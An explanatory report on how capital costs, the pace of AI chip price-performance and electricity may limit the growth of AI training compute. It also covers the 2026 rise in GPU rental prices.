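# Capital costs, chip progress and electricity as limits on the pace of AI development

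## What makes AI capability grow, and where could money, chips and power slow it?

Today's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems are models that learn from examples. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers inside a model until it predicts text well or completes tasks correctly. This work consists of additions and multiplications of decimal numbers, each called a floating-point operation (FLOP). A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks the field's inputs and results.

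Companies achieved that growth by spending more each year on chips, which were also improving, and by finding the electricity to run them. More expensive capital, slower chip progress or a shortage of electricity could therefore slow the growth. One possible result is a long period in which AI keeps improving, but markedly more slowly than in 2022–2026. This differs from a plateau, in which AI stops improving, and from a collapse of investment, in which spending falls sharply but AI could still improve for a while.

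### Dollars times operations per dollar

A short equation holds most of what the argument needs:

Training compute (FLOP) = spending ($) × operations per dollar (FLOP/$)

The second factor depends on price-performance, the computing performance that an inflation-adjusted dollar spent on hardware buys. The two factors multiply, so if a company doubles its budget and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing, its compute grows by a factor of 2.8.

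Vladimir Nesov's 2025 online essay *Slowdown After 2028* applies this equation to real machines. By his estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia chips that together performed 7 × 10^18 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, or FLOP/s. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas was to reach about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 2026, a rise of roughly 160 times in four years, or 3.55x a year. Price-performance improved about 1.4x a year, so spending has to grow about 2.5x a year to account for the rest (3.55 ÷ 1.4). Nesov's direct count of building costs gives a similar rate of 2.35x a year, from $4–5 billion for a 2024 system to $22–28 billion for Abilene.

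If the budget for each new system stops growing, compute will still grow as chips improve, but by only 1.4x a year instead of 3.55x. Tenfold growth would then take 6.8 years instead of 1.8. Nesov expects this slowdown by about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

Growth in a company's total stock of computing would slow less abruptly than growth in its purchases, because old chips keep working. If a company's purchases of computing had grown 3.55x a year until its budget froze, its stock would still double in the first frozen year, then grow 1.7x and 1.6x in the next two. Its growth would then gradually approach 1.4x a year.

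Epoch AI's figures fit the same equation. Its dashboard shows training costs growing 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar growing 1.49x a year since 2023, which multiply to 5.2x. Epoch's estimate for training compute is 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Much of the gap between Nesov's 3.55x and Epoch's 5x is probably due to longer training runs. A separate Epoch analysis found that frontier runs have become about 1.4x longer each year. A longer run uses the chips for more months, so in dollars it counts as spending. Longer runs can add little further growth. Epoch calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on trend the longest ones will reach that length around 2027.

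Growth can also be estimated from the supply of chips instead of the budget. A commenter under Nesov's essay estimated that the computing in a single training run grows about 3.4x a year, by multiplying the growth in computing per square millimetre of chip (1.35x), the area of AI chips that factories produce (1.65x) and the share of those chips used in one run (1.5x). The share can't pass 100%, so that factor must eventually fall to 1. But factories could keep expanding, and the commenter's guess for the slow period is 1.56x a year, somewhat faster than Nesov's 1.4x. Part of the disagreement is about chip designers' profit margins, which might shrink if investment slowed. Nesov replied that this would be a one-time saving, worth less than three years of growth at the slower pace.

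### Where the limits enter

Money affects the first factor. Building data centres requires capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle. Neoclouds, younger companies that rent out AI chips, depend heavily on borrowing. All these companies have a cost of capital, the yearly return that their lenders and shareholders require. For a borrower, the cost of capital includes a credit spread, the extra yield over government bonds of the same maturity. When the cost of capital rises, a chip has to earn more each year to justify its purchase.

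Chips affect the second factor. A faster chip makes computing cheaper only if its price rises less than its speed, and that price includes parts such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the chip that feeds it data. The price of electricity is part of the cost of every operation, and a late grid connection delays computing by leaving finished, paid-for hardware idle.

AI companies use part of their compute to serve customers. The rest, called R&D compute, goes to training and research experiments.

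### Better methods

Researchers also improve algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching a given level of capability with less computing. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. For example, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train, with methods three times as efficient as those of the base year, has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

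Estimates of the gain vary a lot. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 on one basic measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates 4x to 5x a year from two families of Meta's models, with intervals from almost no gain to 10x. In *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the growth of effective compute at about 12x a year and credits algorithms with roughly 40% of it.

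The two parts of effective compute are not independent, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold algorithmic gain over ten years with new measurements and finds that the gain depends heavily on scale. For a model trained with 10^16 FLOP, tiny by current standards, the decade's gain might be only 20-fold. Most of the improvement measured at 2023 scale came from replacing the LSTM, an older design for processing text, with the transformer, the design behind current language models. If many better methods help mainly in large models, slower growth in computing also reduces the gain from algorithms.

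### Why steady progress takes exponential inputs

Scaling laws are regularities that researchers found by training models of many sizes and measuring their errors. The usual measure is loss, which is lower when a model predicts held-out text better. Leaving aside the part of the loss that no model can remove, the relation is a power law:

L = A × C^(−α)

Here C is effective compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. Halving L requires multiplying C by 2^(1/α). *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this is about 90x for one widely used set of estimates. Each further halving takes another 90x, so two halvings take 8,100x and three take 729,000x. With algorithms held fixed, a developer whose compute grows 3.55x a year halves the loss in about three and a half years, while one whose compute grows 1.4x a year takes more than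 thirteen.

So a constant pace of improvement needs compute to multiply by a constant factor every year. Ord objects that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed without changing how it grows with quality. If that growth is exponential, it is still exponential after a year of better methods, only from a starting point a third as high. This may be too pessimistic, because Fogelson and colleagues read the findings of Gundlach's team as evidence that some advances raise α itself, and a higher α reduces the compute needed for every later halving.

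*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues for the claim in its title, but acknowledges that nobody has established that these doublings occur at a regular pace in AI. Scaling also requires large budgets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing cost of a current frontier training run at about $500 million and cites projections of $1–10 billion for the next generation.

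### Three paths, and what "flattening" means

Suppose three developers start with the same amount of computing. The first continues on the exponential path, growing 3.55x a year, and after ten years has about 320,000 times as much. The second grows 1.4x a year and has 29 times as much. The third has reached a plateau and still has what it started with. The 1.4x path is also exponential, and 29-fold growth in a decade would be exceptional in most industries.

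Whether the middle path is "flattening", as people often describe it, depends on the measure. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5x a year since. The growth rate fell steeply while the additions kept getting larger.

Capability is even harder to measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If a task consists of independent steps and a model fails 1% of them, it completes a ten-step task 90% of the time, and its 50% horizon is 69 steps. Halving the error rate raises the ten-step score to 95% and doubles the horizon to 138 steps. Halving it again raises the score only to 97.5% but doubles the horizon once more.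 With repeated halvings, the horizon therefore grows exponentially while the score levels off, even though both describe the same model. Fogelson and colleagues derive a general version of this result, in which the horizon grows roughly in proportion to one divided by the error rate per step. Real tasks are more complicated, because steps depend on each other and a good model can catch its own mistakes.

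The table applies this to the worked example, with algorithms held fixed.

| Measure | Budget grows 2.5x a year | Budget stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars per new training system | Exponential growth | Flat |
| Operations per second | 3.55x a year | 1.4x a year |
| A score that rises with the logarithm of compute, as the ECI roughly does | Straight line | Straight line, about a quarter as steep |
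| Time horizon | Exponential growth | Slower exponential growth |
| Percentage score on a fixed test | Levels off near 100% | Levels off near 100%, but later |

The economic effect can't be inferred from any single row of the table. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One has to check an AI system's code after every few hours' worth of work, and gains less and less from better models because accuracy on tasks of that length can't exceed 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and benefits from every improvement.

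### The case for a long, gentle ascent

The recent pace of AI progress has required exponential growth in spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts AI capex in 2026 at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once they can no longer increase that share, keeping their compute growing 4x a year would mean more than doubling world capex annually, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, compute growth would fall back towards the rate at which chips improve, and developers would continue to train better models, but more slowly.

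Ord reaches a similar position from the scaling laws. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), he accepts that the gains are steady but objects that inputs can't keep growing exponentially forever. In *How well does RL scale?* (2025), he argues that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, gains surprisingly little capability from extra computing. He expects longer timelines as a result.

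The philosopher David Thorstad made the resource argument earlier, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), against the more extreme claim that self-improving AI will race far beyond human intelligence at an accelerating rate. His model for how rapid growth ends is Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. Packing more transistors into the same area takes more energy and risks overheating the circuit. New chip factories cost billions, so manufacturers find it increasingly hard to keep up the pace by spending more. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. Thorstad expects any route to better AI to meet similar obstacles, and thinks growth will slow at least while engineers look for a way round them. He adds that ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry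 kept Moore's law going only with enormous increases in labour and capital.

He uses world population to warn against extrapolation. Its growth accelerated for much of the twentieth century, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity by 2026. He cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad's argument is a good one against assuming an explosion, but it is weaker as a forecast of slow progress, because it gives no date and is consistent with a decade of fast exponential growth. Two of its supporting points are also weaker now. It relies on transistor counts, which don't measure price-performance, and Epoch AI finds that price-performance has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Thorstad also wrote that nobody had offered a plausible performance measure that grows exponentially, but time horizons are now an obvious candidate.

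Forum writers have taken the same reasoning further. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, treats the end of Moore's law as the first of several limits, followed by algorithms, data and the slowness of real-world experiments. It concludes that AI will follow an S-shaped curve and level off near the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers all human knowledge. Predicting a plateau is a much stronger claim than predicting a gradual rise. Commenters replied that better algorithms must exist, because people learn from far less data than language models do. One accepted the S-curve but put its top far above human level. *The future of growth*, by Magnus Vinding, cites physicists' estimates of the ultimate limits of computation, which in theory allow Moore's law a few more centuries, but argues that engineering and economics will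 end it much sooner.

### The case against

Sceptics of the slowdown argue that developers can compensate for more expensive inputs, most obviously with higher revenue. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which would buy a lot of chips even at higher prices. Better algorithms could also help. If they improve 3x a year regardless, the fall in annual hardware growth from 3.55x to 1.4x becomes a milder fall in effective compute growth, from about 10.7x to 4.2x. A commenter on Harris's *Summary* (2024) of Thorstad's paper objected that bottlenecks are not independent, because a developer short of data can use compute to produce more, and one short of ideas can build a bigger model.

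The most ambitious proposal for offsetting a slowdown is to have AI do the research. Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find still better algorithms. They ask how much faster new improvements arrive when algorithmic efficiency is 1% higher, with human labour and training compute held constant. If improvements arrive less than 1% faster, progress from the loop dies out. At exactly 1%, progress is exponential, and above 1% it accelerates even without growth in outside inputs. They roughly estimate that acceleration requires each extra ECI point to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the increase has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and they think it has been rising. On these estimates, AI-assisted research can soften a slowdown but can't yet replace growth in computing. They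 list power and capital among the things that may constrain that growth.

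## How fast are AI chips still improving?

IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from a policy institute, cites an Epoch AI estimate that better chips have supplied about 27% of the growth in training compute so far, with the rest coming from more chips and longer training. Nesov's slow path of 1.4x a year relies on better chips alone and assumes they will keep improving at their historical rate after spending levels off. Engineers have predicted the end of Moore's law for decades, and if they are right this time, growth on the slow path will be below 1.4x a year.

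### Four trends with one name

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Moore's law in this sense describes transistor density, the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) that fit in a given area. People also use the name for trends in clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes each second), cost per transistor, and computing per dollar. Only computing per dollar enters directly into the equation for training compute.

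Transistor density, cost per transistor and computing per dollar can improve at different rates. Shrinking transistors raises density, but it lowers the cost of each one only if the price of a wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory prints chips, rises more slowly than the number of transistors on it. If a new manufacturing process doubles the transistors on each wafer but makes the wafer 80% more expensive, each transistor is only 10% cheaper. Computing per dollar can also rise without any change in density or cost per transistor, if designers arrange the same transistors into circuits that do more useful computation.

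### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Until about 2005, smaller transistors also ran faster without making the chip hotter. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues explained why in 1974. Every time a transistor switches, it charges a tiny capacitor, which takes energy proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. Dennard scaling means shrinking all the transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor. With a factor of 1.4, roughly one generation of chips, the consequences are:

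1. Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip.
2. The capacitance falls by 1.4x and the transistor switches 1.4x faster, so the clock can run 40% faster.
3. The energy per switch falls by about 2.8x, because the capacitance falls by 1.4x and the squared voltage by 2x.
4. Each transistor switches 1.4x as often with 2.8x less energy, so it uses half the power.
5. Twice as many transistors at half the power produce the same heat per unit of area.

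In practice, this meant that transistor counts doubled and clock speeds rose 40% every two years, while the power consumption of a chip of a given size stayed the same, according to the computer scientist Christian Märtin, as quoted by the chip company Rambus.

This worked only as long as the voltage kept falling. A transistor needs a minimum voltage to switch on, and as that threshold is lowered, the current that leaks through when the transistor is supposed to be off grows exponentially. Current also began to leak through the extremely thin insulating layer under the gate. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), the limits were a voltage of about 1 volt and an insulator about seven atoms thick. In 2007 manufacturers redesigned the insulator with materials such as hafnium oxide. This eased the insulator problem, but the voltage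 stayed close to its limit.

With the voltage fixed, the energy per switch falls by only 1.4x each generation. If the clock still speeds up by 40%, each transistor uses as much power as before, and with twice as many of them in the same area, the heat per unit of area doubles. Over five generations it would increase 32-fold. To avoid this, manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds, and Physics Today's *Why we need to reinvent the transistor* (2010) dates the plateau to around 2005. Even at a fixed clock speed, heat per unit of area rises by about 40% a generation, so designers have to improve the cooling or keep part of the chip idle.

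Progress in general-purpose processors has slowed sharply. In a 2022 interview, Pethokoukis and Thompson's *The End of Moore's Law and the Future of Computers*, MIT innovation researcher Neil Thompson said chips still ran at about 3 gigahertz, as they had in 2005. These processors improved 52% a year at their peak, but by one measure the rate had fallen to 3.5%.

### How AI chips kept getting faster

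AI avoided most of this because its arithmetic can be done in parallel. Training a model consists mainly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and the multiplications don't have to wait for each other, so thousands of slow circuits can replace one very fast circuit. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia first sold for video games, already worked this way. A chip with twice the transistors can do roughly twice the arithmetic for AI, as long as engineers can power and cool it and keep it supplied with data. Extra transistors help much less with an ordinary program in which each step needs the result of the last.

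Specialised circuits brought a further gain. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces the changes through 102 Nvidia data-centre chips. In 2017 Nvidia introduced the Tensor Core, a circuit that multiplies two 4×4 grids of numbers and adds a third. This takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. The Tensor Core does them all in one clock cycle, while an ordinary core does one of each in the same time.

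Designers also shortened the numbers that chips work with. A computer can store a number in 32 bits, or in 16 with less precision. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, and halving their length roughly doubles a chip's speed. AI turned out to need surprisingly little precision, so common formats shrank from 32 bits to 8 or even 4.

Some of these gains can happen only once. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which together make chips roughly eight times as fast, and only two more halvings are possible before a number is a single bit. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) concludes that most of the easy gains from lower precision were gone by 2025. Nvidia also made a one-time gain by taking chip area away from 64-bit arithmetic, which some scientific computing needs and AI doesn't. As a result, AMD's top chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast as Nvidia's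 at 64-bit work. Nvidia doubled peak speed again by letting its chips skip zeros, but this works only where at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero.

Thompson thinks specialisation is also mostly a one-off gain. He compares a general-purpose processor to a Swiss Army knife and a specialised chip to a screwdriver. Replacing the knife with a screwdriver is a big improvement, but after that the screwdriver gets only slightly better. Nvidia had claimed a gain of about 100x from specialisation, which Thompson considered small beside the gains from decades of Moore's law. Nvidia has nevertheless improved its Tensor Cores several times, and later versions handle larger grids and more number formats.

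Higher transistor density has been the most reliable source of repeated gains, although Thompson thought in 2022 that these gains were close to ending. Designers can also keep making chips bigger. The equipment that prints chips can expose only a limited area at once, so Nvidia joined two pieces of silicon into one processor for Blackwell, the generation it launched in 2024, and it could join more. But twice the silicon costs roughly twice as much to make, so a bigger package raises a chip's speed far more than the computing it delivers per dollar. A bigger package also needs more electricity. The rated power of Nvidia's top chip rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025.

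### The speed of a single chip

Estimates of how fast individual chips improve differ widely. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimates that 16-bit speed grows by 36% a year, but gives no uncertainty interval. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate 62% a year for Nvidia's data-centre chips between 2007 and 2025, and 69% for the fastest chip of each year. That is only slightly below the growth rate of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still worked.

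Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the choice of chips. Studies like Rahman's include many products that few AI developers use, and they count the special grid operations that Tensor Cores perform separately from ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. If almost everyone uses Tensor Cores, it makes little sense to ignore them. However, the higher figure uses 32-bit speed for the years before 2016, when Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits. It therefore includes the one-time gain from switching to shorter numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues say that 16-bit circuits and Tensor Cores together raised speed about tenfold. Without this tenfold gain, the speed of the fastest chips would have grown about 48% a year over the 18 years instead of 69%.

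Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has suggested a much faster rate of 25x every five years, or about 90% a year, which is often called Huang's law. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that such claims compare 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones. Roughly a fourfold gain in that comparison comes from less precise arithmetic rather than better hardware.

### What a dollar buys

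The speed of each year's fastest Nvidia chip rose 69% a year, but its launch price also rose 23% a year, so speed per dollar rose about 37% a year.

An older Epoch AI study covered 470 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021 and divided each chip's 32-bit speed by its price. Performance per dollar grew by 33% a year (95% interval 29–36%), doubling every 2.46 years. It grew faster, by about 40% a year, for the 26 GPU models that researchers had used in notable AI work, but the small sample makes that estimate less certain (95% interval 25–57%). The study attributed part of the faster growth to AI researchers switching to better chips.

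Epoch AI's newer estimate is that computing performance per dollar is improving by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36–66%. Epoch took quarterly sales of 24 chips from 2023 to 2025, added up the computing performance they provided, and divided it by the money spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. Chips that sold more therefore count for more in the estimate.

| What was measured | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
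|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit speed per dollar, 470 GPUs (Epoch AI) | 2006–2021 | 33% | 29–36% (95%) |
| 32-bit speed per dollar, GPUs used for AI (Epoch AI) | 2006–2021 | 40% | 25–57% (95%) |
| 16-bit speed per dollar, all Nvidia data-centre chips (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 41% | |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips sold (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 49% | 36–66% (90%) |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar, all Nvidia data-centre chips (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 8% | |

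The 49% is an average over an uneven period. From the start of 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year because buyers spent most of their money on Nvidia's H100 and the similar H200. Blackwell chips then took over most of the spending, and performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year. The average dollar in 2025 bought 91% more computing than in 2024.

Three years cover little more than one such changeover, so the estimated growth rate depends heavily on the dates chosen. Comparing only the first quarter of 2023 with the last quarter of 2025 gives about 40% a year instead of 49%. The surge had also faded by the end of 2025. Epoch's quarterly data imply a gain of only about 2% between the third and fourth quarters, when most spending was already on Blackwell chips. Epoch's interval reflects how well a straight line fits the twelve quarters, so it doesn't measure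 how much the next generation will improve.

### Why the answer depends on the ruler

For its purchase-based figure, Epoch multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that doubles its speed only by halving the length of its numbers therefore doesn't score higher, which makes the 49% figure seem more reliable than Huang's law. But the adjustment doesn't always cancel the gain from shorter numbers. Blackwell Ultra, the improved 2025 version of Blackwell, performs about 3.1 times as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, rather than the usual two, so it scores about 55% higher when Epoch's method uses its 4-bit speed instead of its 8-bit speed. The GB300, which belongs to this family, delivers 32% more per dollar than its predecessor, the GB200, on Epoch's measure, but much of that advantage may be available only to developers who can use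 4-bit arithmetic.

The choice of numerical precision can also make progress look too slow. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts only 32-bit speeds, although modern training typically uses shorter number formats, which chips process faster.

All these estimates use peak speeds from specification sheets. A chip reaches its peak only when data arrives as fast as it can process it. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor, has improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI finds that the bandwidth of AI chips doubles about every four years. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that Nvidia's 16-bit speed has grown 32.5% a year relative to bandwidth. To keep a new chip fully used, a program therefore has to do about four times as many calculations with each piece of data as it did on a chip five years older.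 If it can't, part of the extra speed the buyer paid for goes unused.

Despite weak growth in bandwidth per dollar, computing systems can still improve in ways that peak speed doesn't measure. Epoch AI's index of how much work AI hardware can do for agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks for users) accounts for memory and communication between chips. This capacity grew 4.6x in a year, while total computing capacity, measured by peak arithmetic speed, grew 2.6x. Both figures are totals rather than gains per dollar, so part of the increase came from extra spending. Still, usable capacity grew faster than peak arithmetic, whereas a worsening memory bottleneck would have made it grow more slowly.

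Epoch's chip prices are not directly comparable across companies. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch uses the price that outside customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. For chips that Google and Amazon designed for their own data centres, it uses what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. An AI developer renting the TPU from Google would save less than this suggests, because the rent would also include Google's profit margin.

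This had only a small effect on the 2023–2025 trend. Excluding the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2, but not Google's other chips, would lower the average performance per dollar at the end of 2025 by about 6%. The effect may grow, since the total computing power of the Google chips shipped by its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch. If buyers keep moving from Nvidia's chips to Google's, Epoch's average will rise even in years when neither company improves its chips.

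Epoch AI's purchase-based figure also excludes server costs. Its separate series for leading data-centre chips includes each chip's share of the server cost and adjusts for inflation with a different price index. Rahman (2024) finds that performance per dollar improves by around 30% each year. For someone planning a data centre, a price that includes the server is more useful than the price of the chip alone.

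### Is progress getting harder to buy?

The eighteen-fold fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They divided the chip industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get a rough count of researchers. To keep transistor density doubling every two years, the industry had to increase the number of researchers by about 7% a year, or double it every ten years.

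Factories have become more expensive too. According to Thompson, a leading factory cost $20–22 billion in 2022. About 25 companies once made the most advanced chips, but only three could still afford to. Thompson also saw no new general-purpose technology ready to replace shrinking transistors. Optical computing might suit some calculations, and he expected quantum computers to serve as specialised machines alongside ordinary ones.

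Bloom and his co-authors measured density, though, and AI chips have improved in many other ways. Their result also doesn't rule out continued progress if the industry can afford many more researchers. According to Epoch's sales data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from under $4 billion at the start of 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025. Much of this money goes to chip designers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that the components of the chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost about $53 billion in 2025, a little over a quarter of what buyers spent on AI chips that year. The two figures don't cover exactly the same chips, but the gap is large enough to pay for a lot of research. If the industry used it to double its research effort, that would offset about ten years of declining research productivity.

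The extra money has already brought results. Advanced packaging, which places several pieces of silicon and stacks of memory side by side on a common base, lets designers build processors larger than a factory can print in one piece. Smaller pieces also waste less silicon, because a defect ruins less of the wafer. Google and Amazon save money by designing chips for their own needs and keeping the profit that would otherwise go to Nvidia. In 2017, Nvidia's top chip was five times as fast as AMD's at 16-bit arithmetic, but by 2025 AMD's was 12% faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that this threatens Nvidia's dominance, partly because Nvidia has better software, but stronger competition could eventually force prices down.

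Some of these savings are also one-offs, since a company can cut out Nvidia's profit margin only once. And the cost of memory limits the savings from better processors. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that memory accounted for nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs. Halving the cost of everything else would cut the total component cost by only about 17%.

Chip progress is also vulnerable to a slowdown in AI spending. The simple equation for training compute treats spending and operations per dollar as separate factors, but spending on chips pays for the research that improves the next ones. If AI budgets stopped growing, research budgets at chip companies would probably stop growing too. Figures from Bloom et al. imply that if research effort stayed constant, the rate of improvement would fall by about half over ten years. If that roughly holds for computing per dollar, growth would fall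 from 1.4x a year to about 1.2x. Progress on the slow path would therefore keep slowing.

### Has computing per dollar slowed?

Computing per dollar from Nvidia's flagship chips has grown more slowly since 2020 than the 49% average. Epoch estimates that the GB300 of 2025 delivers about 37 times as much computing per dollar as the P100 of 2016, also a gain of 49% a year. But it delivers only about 3.7 times as much as the A100 of 2020, or 30% a year, perhaps a few points more after a full adjustment for inflation. Most of the nine-year gain therefore came before 2020, at 70% a year or more, in the years when Tensor Cores appeared.

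Growth in computing per dollar slowed after 2020 from an exceptionally fast few years, but it hasn't fallen clearly below the 33% a year that Epoch found for 2006–2021. In early 2023 the H100 delivered only 27% more computing per dollar than the A100, a chip two years older, but rapid gains in 2024 and 2025 made up for that weak start. The slowdown does not resemble that of general-purpose processors, which almost stopped improving.

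A weakness of Nesov's estimate of 1.4x a year is that much of the past growth came from gains that designers can't repeat. Without the factor of ten from 16-bit circuits and Tensor Cores, computing per dollar in Nvidia's fastest chips would have grown about 21% a year instead of 37%. The lower rate is probably too pessimistic as a forecast, because it assumes that nobody will find another such gain, and engineers have found several since 2005. If they keep finding them, 1.4x is reasonable. If they don't, 1.2x is more likely, and a tenfold improvement in computing per dollar would take about twelve years instead of seven.

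All of this describes purchases up to the end of 2025, before the price rises of 2026.

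## Why did computing power become more expensive in 2026?

The rent for an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, from about $1.70 an hour to $2.35, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm. The H100 dates from 2022 and did not improve over those months. Most people in the market had expected its rent to fall considerably, because Nvidia was shipping large numbers of Blackwell chips, which do the same work much more cheaply.

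### Production cost, purchase price and rent

A chip's production cost is what its designer pays for silicon, memory and assembly. The purchase price adds the designer's profit. The rental price, usually quoted per GPU per hour, is what a cloud company charges customers to use the chip. It has to cover the server, the building and the electricity as well as the chip. Better technology lowers the production cost of a given amount of computing, but it lowers the purchase and rental prices only when sellers have to compete for customers.

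Suppose a new chip does three times the work of an old one and rents for $6 an hour. While new chips are available, customers can get an old chip's worth of work for $2, so nobody will pay more than that for the old chip. Once the new chips sell out, a customer for whom an hour on the old chip is worth $5 might pay $4 for it rather than go without. The new chips have still added to the world's computing power, but they haven't made computing cheaper for that customer.

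Export controls have sharply raised the price of AI chips in China without changing what they cost to make. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, a rack of Blackwell B300 chips sells for about $600,000 internationally and reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China, where US rules forbid its sale.

### What happened to rents

Every month SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 cloud companies and other buyers and sellers of computing power. It reports the range covering the middle half of prices, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and the $1.70 and $2.35 figures are the midpoints of these ranges. SemiAnalysis checks the results against real transactions, including a few that it arranged itself. The price history published with its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* goes back to 2023 and also shows a composite index, which combines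 the survey with prices collected from clouds and online marketplaces.

| Period | One-year H100 contract, per hour | Midpoint | Composite H100 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 | |
| April–June 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 | $4.77 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 | $2.80 |
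| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 | |

The latest one-year figure in this series is for April 2026. By then, H100 rental prices had recovered roughly half of their earlier fall and were about the same as two years before.

The composite index barely moved during the same months. One likely reason is that cloud companies seldom change their fixed prices for on-demand computing, which customers can rent by the hour and give up at any time. SemiAnalysis explains that when demand rises, the share of chips in use changes before the price does. From February 2026 it listed on-demand H100s as sold out, so the posted price was of little use to new customers. Most of the market uses privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer.

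On-demand listings also tend to be higher because customers can leave when they want, while one-year customers are committed and typically pay 25% in advance. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports two H100 figures for mid-October: $2.74 an hour for completed rentals from neoclouds and a median of $3.53 for advertised on-demand rates. It doesn't name the indexes behind these figures, so the gap between them is more useful than the exact levels. S&P Global Energy, which launched daily assessments of GPU rents in December 2026, says the chip's generation, the provider, the type of service and the contract all make comparable computing hard to price.

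Rents for other chips rose even faster. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports Ornn Data figures cited by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in October 2026. Since January, rents had risen 35% for the H100, 120% for the Blackwell B200 and 160% for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. In November the neocloud IREN told investors that it had contracted H100s "at double the original pricing", according to NewsBreak's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*.

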